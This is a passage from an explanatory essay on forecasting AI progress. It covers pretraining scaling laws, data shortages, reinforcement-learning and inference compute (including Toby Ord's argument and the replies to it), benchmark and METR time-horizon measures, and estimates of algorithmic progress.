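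The million-fold figure depends on Kaplan's formula, which has no term for unpredictable text. Ord described it to 80,000 Hours as the increase in compute needed to halve the remaining error. If that means the reducible loss, the Chinchilla formula gives a much smaller increase, about 90 times the compute with the original values and 50 times with the corrected ones. At 5× growth a year, either would take less than three years. But the reducible loss is already a small part of the total. For a model like Chinchilla, the original formula gives a total loss of about 1.94, and tripling compute lowers it to 1.90. This raises the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 14.4 to 15 percent. The formula does not show how such a change affects which tasks a model can complete.

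### How far the fits can be extended

Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget training runs used at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP each. Chinchilla used about 200 times as much, and Grok 4, the largest known run as of July 2026, used nearly 900 times as much as Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large models to compare, and they noticed that the best model size grew somewhat more slowly at high budgets than a power law predicts.

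Researchers have since tested how well the formula extrapolates. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used Hoffmann's own data. The formula matched the data well when fitted to all the runs. When fitted only to small runs, it poorly predicted runs with up to 50 times more compute, and the errors grew with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a newer one that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. On the runs furthest from the fitted ones in one dataset, the two had similar errors when fitted to a full grid of model and data sizes, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large when both were fitted to an L-shaped selection from that grid.

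*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because their slopes can differ between regimes. The advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data depends less on the exact fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is proportional to compute raised to the power (α−β)/(α+β). A tenfold increase in compute raises this ratio by 25 percent with the original exponents but lowers it by 6 percent with the corrected ones.

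Forecasts can also be wrong if they assume that firms aim for the lowest loss. Using about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that calculation leaves out the cost of running the finished model, which is lower for a smaller model. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites work by Sardana and colleagues, which found that training a smaller model for longer can be the better choice when demand is high. By the corrected formula, halving the best model size and doubling the data raises the reducible loss by only 3 percent, while roughly halving the cost of running the model. Going to a quarter of the size raises it by 12 percent, equivalent to losing almost half the training compute. The scaling laws still work for such models, since Gadre and colleagues, whom *To Memorize or to Retrieve* also cites, found that loss remained predictable well past the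 optimal amount of data. But a firm that expects more customers may choose a smaller model and get less improvement from the same growth in compute.

#### Running short of data

If parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a run with 5 times the compute needs about 2.2 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens. By the same projection, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used entirely for pretraining would need about 42 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. If compute then grew 5× a year for three more years, a run would need around 470 trillion tokens.

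A developer who had run out of new text could still build larger models, but that would shrink only the A/N^α term. The table uses the corrected formula to show how much of today's reducible loss would remain if compute tripled every year.

| Years | Data grows with the model | Data stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 84% |
| 2 | 68% | 73% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% |
| 5 | 38% | 56% |

A forecaster could easily miss the small difference in the first year. Over time, though, the reducible loss of a model with fixed data approaches a floor at 49 percent of its initial value, however much compute the model uses.

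In practice developers reuse text or generate more of it. Hoffmann and colleagues did not study this, because their runs used each text less than once on average. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a formula that converts each reused or derived token into an equivalent amount of fresh text and then applies the usual scaling law. A run can be limited by compute, by data or by the size of its model, and a larger compute budget brings the expected gains only in the first case. Work by Bi and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that developers with better data should use fewer tokens per parameter.

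### Reinforcement learning compute

Pretraining laws cover a shrinking part of what developers do, because reinforcement learning now uses much more compute than it did before 2024. Researchers usually measure the results of reinforcement learning as a pass rate, the share of problems a model solves. Unlike loss, a pass rate can't improve beyond 100 percent, so researchers need a different kind of curve to relate it to compute.

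Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and every 100 steps measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held back. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B have nothing to do with the constants in the Chinchilla formula.)

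In one set of runs with the team's recommended method, B was about 2. With that value, a model has made 10 percent of its possible gain at a third of C_mid, 50 percent at C_mid, 90 percent at three times C_mid and 99 percent at nine times. Successive triplings of compute therefore add 40, 40 and 9 percentage points. If compute grows at a constant rate, performance improves greatly for a while and then hardly at all, unless the developer changes something else.

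Changes in method can move the performance ceiling. In one comparison, a more precise number format in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing the model to write longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Many other popular techniques mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. A larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to surpass the smaller one.

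The team correctly forecast the pass rate of their longest run at 100,000 GPU-hours from its first 50,000. But that is only a doubling of compute, with the same model and problems. The run was also small compared with those of leading firms. It would have cost about $330,000 at the $3.30 an hour that customers paid for a GB200 on long contracts in 2025, while GPT-4.5's final training run cost roughly $400 million.

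The shape of the curve has proved hard to determine in later work. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that, a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute fits about as well as one with a plateau. Both laws extrapolated reliably to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. If developers increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, as one estimate cited by Epoch AI suggests, they exceed that twofold range in about five weeks.

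The results of reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size for reinforcement learning follows a power law in compute. Both results suggest that developers will have to keep increasing pretraining compute to get the most from reinforcement learning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that models pretrained with similar compute can differ widely after post-training, so pretraining compute alone only roughly predicts how the finished model will perform.

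### Ord's case against reinforcement learning and inference

A reasoning model can also do better if it uses more compute on each task, usually by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compared this with reinforcement learning and argued that both take a lot of compute for the progress they bring.

His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Using about 100 times more compute per question raised accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Increasing reinforcement learning compute by the same factor raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, fits this estimate. Accuracy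 rose from 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

Ord then made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, by Jones and by Epoch AI, suggest that matching the gain from one such step through inference takes about 1,000 times more compute per task. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more training compute. The table shows how long each increase would take if compute for that purpose grew 5× a year.

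| Way of using compute | Increase for one GPT-sized step | Time at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100× | 2.9 years |
| Inference per task | 1,000× | 4.3 years |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000× | 8.6 years |

Ord attributes part of the difference to how little information reinforcement learning provides. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, while in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether its answer was right. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

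Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because it started from such a small share of training compute. By July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, further increases would no longer be cheap. The drawback of scaling inference is that a firm pays for longer reasoning every time a customer uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

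In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord predicted "a bit of slowdown this year" but did not expect progress to stop soon. He thought most firms could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also expected developers to return to pretraining and use a mix of all three methods.

### Replies to Ord

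Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the high cost of inference falls quickly, though it accepts that using more inference is often cheaper than doing more reinforcement learning and that harder tasks often require longer outputs. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in two to three years.

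Some of that fall may be misleading. Epoch notes that developers often make models cheaper by training small ones to imitate large ones, and that the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. The falling cost also applies to a fixed level of ability, so the most capable models at any given time can remain expensive.

Epoch also questions the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the compute numbers from the o1 charts and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also steepen the curve. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance improved more than twice as fast with each increase in compute under the recommended method as under an older one, GRPO. That is about the gap Ord found between reinforcement learning and inference, although the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. Ord's exact ratios are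 therefore weak evidence about current models, but his point that the early gains, which took little compute, cannot last does not depend on them.

Extending inference also has limits, because a model can work with only a certain amount of text at a time, around a million tokens for some models in 2026. Beyond that, it has to compress its earlier reasoning, and Ord guesses that gains from longer reasoning become somewhat smaller. Developers could instead run several copies of a model in parallel, but each copy would see only part of the others' work.

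Other critics question whether cost per unit of performance is the right measure. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query might be worth paying for if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. A commenter in the discussion thread pointed to OpenAI's argument that the value of better models may also grow exponentially. Ord had already written in *The Scaling Paradox* that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If they did, customers would keep paying for exponential growth in compute until chips, power or data ran short.

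## From training loss to benchmark scores and task length

Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token of a text, but forecasters usually want to know which tasks it can complete. These two abilities can improve at different rates, partly because many tasks require a chain of correct steps. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, each a single token, and any mistake makes it wrong. A model that gets each step right with probability p then succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 50 to 70 percent lowers the loss per step by 0.34 and raises the success rate from 0.1 to 3 percent. Raising p from 70 to 90 percent lowers the loss by less, 0.25, but raises the success rate from 3 to 35 percent.

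### The S-shaped curve

Like pass rates in reinforcement learning, scores on benchmarks (standard tests) tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. A simple version is

score / (1 − score) = a × C^b

where C is training compute and the left side is the odds of a correct answer. On a hypothetical benchmark with b = 0.74, ten times the compute always multiplies the odds by about 5.4. The gain in points depends on where the model starts.

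| Part of the curve | Score before | Score with 10× the compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1.2% | 6.2% | 5 points |
| Middle | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Top | 96.3% | 99.3% | 3 points |

If compute grows 5× a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A forecaster who had seen only the bottom of the curve would expect slow progress. Extending the middle of the curve in a straight line would soon give scores above 100 percent. Real curves can also start above zero, since guessing earns 25 percent on a test with four options per question. They can level off below 100 percent if the test contains errors.

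### How predictable benchmark scores are

Early work by Finnveden and by Owen (2024) fitted curves like this to extrapolate benchmark scores. Owen pooled publicly available models from different developers, even though some developers get more ability out of the same compute than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen found forecasting especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. On a 100-question test, a score of 1 percent is one right answer, so a single lucky guess can change the forecast a great deal.

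In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) accounted for differences between developers by looking for abilities that all models share. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families (a family is a set of models of different sizes built in a similar way). A single factor explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and three factors explained about 97 percent. Within each family, the main factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) above 0.9. Families differed in how much ability they gained per FLOP.

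The team then fitted S-curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. Predictions based on the shared factors had a much lower mean squared error than predictions based on compute alone. The team registered its forecasts in May 2024 and compared them that September with 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which followed the predicted curves.

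These results are less useful for someone who knows only a compute budget. The accurate predictions relied on a model's scores on other benchmarks, which don't exist for a model that hasn't been trained yet. A forecaster who starts from compute must also guess how efficiently the future model family will use it.

#### The dispute over emergent abilities

Four of the tasks on which Ruan and colleagues predicted performance came from a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues, which labelled them "emergent". Small models perform at or near chance on such tasks, and performance rises suddenly in larger models. If abilities really appear without warning, no curve fitted to smaller models can predict them.

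Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. An all-or-nothing score can jump while accuracy on each step improves smoothly, as in the ten-step example, and partial credit would remove the jump. Another reply is that the early studies had too few models. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a break. Ruan and colleagues had many more data points and found smooth S-curves on all four tasks: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict when performance would rise sharply.

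Neither reply covers every case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" under other scoring methods. Partial credit also helps a forecaster only if partial success is worth something, and a program that is 90 percent right may still not run.

#### When the extrapolation fails

To test how common smooth improvement is, Lourie and colleagues plotted task performance against pretraining loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. After a simple transformation of the loss, performance closely followed a straight line on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, it fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to extrapolate, showed no trend or jumped abruptly.

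This finding conflicts less with Ruan and colleagues' work than it seems to. An abrupt jump can still follow an S-curve, and Lourie and colleagues sorted the trends by shape rather than measuring how far off forecasts were. But their results are a reason not to rely on any one task, because small changes in the set-up altered the trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them scaled differently there. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved cleanly in one study but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

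Research in 2026 has improved the methods but has not solved the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-curves based on loss. Because the method needs earlier scores, it is more useful to a developer partway through a training run than to an outsider working from a firm's spending plans.

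*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted the loss on correct answers from compute, then predicted benchmark scores from that loss. A model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the predicted curve even though it used about 12 times the compute of the largest runs behind the fit, but Grok 4 used roughly 400,000 times as much compute as this model.

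### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are also short-lived. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate, meaning that the best models reach the top of the scale, within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Ho and colleagues describe the underlying formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

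C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

The formula lets researchers compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose α is 1 for an old and a new benchmark, and one model scores 88 percent on the old and 50 percent on the new. Its capability is then 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is 2 units harder. A second model that scores 88 percent on the new benchmark is 2 units more capable than the first, even if nobody tested it on the old one. Ho and colleagues estimated all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They used no information about release dates or compute, so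 any trend over time comes from the scores.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. In the original paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It therefore makes no sense to call GPT-5 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nor can readers tell from the index how a model will do on a particular test. One version of GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142, scored 78 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19 percent on the much harder FrontierMath.

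A single number works well if models that are good at one thing are good at everything. That is roughly true, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of tests affects the ranking, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index for separate fields such as software engineering and mathematics. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

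Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when improvement sped up across all models. But it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. A few months of faster growth in the index are therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up.

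### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a skilled person needs for a task. The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An easy task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A hard one, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

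METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, it relies on expert estimates instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits this curve to the results:

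success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The value of β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the system should succeed on 77 percent of attempts at half-hour tasks and 23 percent at eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. That ratio is typical, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80 percent horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones.

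A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI systems usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

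#### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

METR has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes longer than 30 hours. If a model solves most of these long tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent, and the estimate of that length depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

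METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to 9 hours when METR changed the data so that the model always succeeded at tasks under 15 minutes, although the altered results were strictly better. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. Leaving out tasks with public descriptions cut the estimate to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did well.

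Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people add to the problem. METR estimates that 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower their 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

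METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that METR's rule for fitting trends also excludes models above that limit. The fitted trend therefore omits the most capable models and cannot show whether growth has since sped up or slowed.

### How the unit changes the apparent pace

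Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F, as long as the training method stays the same. They also found that it predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85:

capability = 0.168 × ln F + constant

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The table applies both formulas to a model with a one-hour horizon and to successors that each use five times as much compute as the model before it, with the same methods. It also shows their scores on the earlier hypothetical benchmark, starting at 30 percent.

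| Year | Training compute | Benchmark score | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 2.35 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 5 | 58% | 2.62 | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 25 | 82% | 2.89 | 7.4 hours |
| 3 | 125 | 94% | 3.16 | 20 hours |

All three columns describe the same models, but they show different trends. The benchmark score rises by 28 points in the first year and 12 in the third, so progress seems to slow down. Capability rises by 0.27 each year, so progress looks steady. The time horizon grows by 1.7 hours in the first year and more than 12 in the third, so progress seems to accelerate. People who disagree about whether AI is improving linearly or exponentially may therefore be disagreeing only about which measure to use.

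These numbers are rough. The 0.168 figure is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, whose values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, five times the compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.0 to 3.3. Better training methods would add to the gains in every column.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no unit shows the true pace of capability gains, because no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does. The spacing between ECI scores, like that between IQ scores, depends on the statistical model used to produce them.

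Nguyen and Fithian found that equal proportional increases in time horizon can differ in difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. Difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose almost steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's type of curve, mostly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems.

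Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for forecasts of week-long or month-long horizons, because nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond the longest existing tasks. Horizons could grow quickly with little gain in ability if difficulty levels off again, or stall while models keep improving if it rises steeply.

### Ability and economic value

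Neither measure shows how much useful work a model can do. The ECI leaves out price and speed, and its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that scaling laws predict technical measures rather than value to users. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as those laws predicted.

Because the time horizon is stated in hours of work, it is easier to mistake for a measure of value. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas employees often rely on knowledge of their project. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour task in METR's terms would take someone who already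 knows the project about 30 to 90 minutes.

Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the time-horizon method, listed further limits in a post for METR (2026). Time horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, far above the 50 percent success rate used for the headline figure. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automated work, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

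The gap is likely to be widest for long scientific or commercial projects. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but none of METR's tasks includes interacting with a person. Kwa therefore considers it an open question whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job independently or would need the same guidance from a manager as a human employee.

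## Algorithmic progress and its dependence on compute

These projections hold training methods constant, but developers improve their methods every year. Forecasters combine growth in compute and progress in methods in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Suppose a firm trains this year's model with four times as much compute as last year's, and its improved methods need only a third as much compute to reach the same performance. Its effective compute has grown 12-fold (4 × 3), meaning that with last year's methods it would have needed 12 times last year's compute to train an equally good model. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute accounts for 56 percent of that growth and the improved methods for 44 percent.

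Effective compute multiplies physical compute by the efficiency gains from better methods, so a forecaster can apply a single scaling law to both. The multiplication relies on the doubtful assumption that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Forecasters who use effective compute usually also make a second doubtful assumption, that methods would keep improving at the same rate if compute budgets grew more slowly.

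### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the standard estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each year's improvements act like a fixed percentage increase in a model's parameters and training data. They fitted this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using how well each model predicted standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute required to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3× a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of between 1.8× and 5.3×.

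That study covered only pretraining. In 2025, Ho and colleagues (a different team with the same lead author) used their combined benchmark scale, which also reflects better post-training, to estimate progress at about 6× a year, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Any such estimate depends on how much capability a model gains from compute alone. On their scale, a 0.3 improvement at constant compute is equivalent to using 6 times the compute if models gain at the average rate of the three Llama generations, 12 times at the lowest of the three rates, and 4.5 times at the highest.

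*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. It draws a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 per year.

Matching an existing model is easier than building a better one, because followers know the ability is achievable and can copy published methods or train on the leader's answers. Later models may also be better tuned to well-known benchmarks, and reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute, which comparisons of training compute leave out. A small model that matches GPT-4 with a sixtieth of its training compute therefore doesn't show that the same methods would make a GPT-4-sized run as effective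 as a run with 60 times the compute and GPT-4's original methods. Forecasting capability gains from compute budgets requires an estimate of how much new methods help at the frontier, where firms have no stronger model to copy.

The table shows what each estimate implies if training compute keeps growing 5× a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute |
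|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 15× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark results, including post-training | 6× (1–50×) | 30× (5–250×) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 80–300× |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concluded in February 2026 that almost all the evidence points to fast algorithmic progress, possibly tenfold a year or more. It also warned that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress depends on firms' spending on data, which compute budgets don't include.

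### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 estimate implies a cumulative gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced it. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older alternatives. The components included the activation functions, the way the network encodes word order, the normalization of its internal signals, and the learning-rate schedule and optimizer used in training. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

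Individually, most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the earlier switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, the changes improved efficiency 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Other researchers' estimates for better data and tokenization (how text is split into tokens) and for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) bring the total to about 76×, which is still some 290 times too small.

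The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to come within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Depends on scale? |
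|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other innovations counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, all the innovations together might yield only about a 20× gain, less than hardware gains over a decade of Moore's law.

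The large-scale figures are a long extrapolation, since the biggest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers well, and similar effort might have made large LSTMs more competitive. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in either direction. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that formulas in which the slope of the scaling law changed fitted the older data almost as well as the one they chose, so those data can't settle whether the slope changed. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything developed after 2023.

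#### Counting the same gain twice

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. A firm that kept using more compute could therefore appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without inventing anything new.

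A forecaster can count the same gain twice by combining a scaling law for Transformers with a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs. The scaling law already includes Transformers' better returns to compute, and the rate of progress counts much of that advantage again.

It also means progress measured against old methods should slow when compute growth slows. The team's compute trend for notable models is 4.1× a year. The cube root of 4.1 is 1.6, which corresponds to growth of 60 percent a year, close to the 63 percent. If the advantage over LSTMs keeps growing with the cube root of compute, this part of algorithmic progress would slow from about 60 to 26 percent a year if compute growth fell to 2× a year, even if researchers were just as inventive.

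Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 raises capability to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the firm gets more compute.

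They also suggest a more optimistic explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If their compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do. In that case, extrapolating from past progress would overstate how much a compute slowdown would slow future progress.

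### Experiments and labour

Slower growth in compute budgets also slows the search for new methods, unless researchers' work can substitute for experiments. If it can, AI systems that do this work could speed up the search even without more chips.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether they can. Suppose the firm whose effective compute grew 12× a year sees its compute growth drop from 4× to 2×.

| Assumption about research | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute |
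|---|---|---|
| Methods improve at the old rate | 3× | 6× |
| Methods slow in proportion to compute | 1.7× | 3.5× |
| AI labour doubles the pace of research | 9× | 18× |

Experiments may be the bottleneck because researchers often can't tell whether a method works without trying it at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the Transformer is equivalent to a 10- to 50-fold increase in compute at large scale, but finds that some compute-dependent improvements bring little benefit, or even do harm, at small scale. A firm that tested only small models could therefore discard its best ideas.

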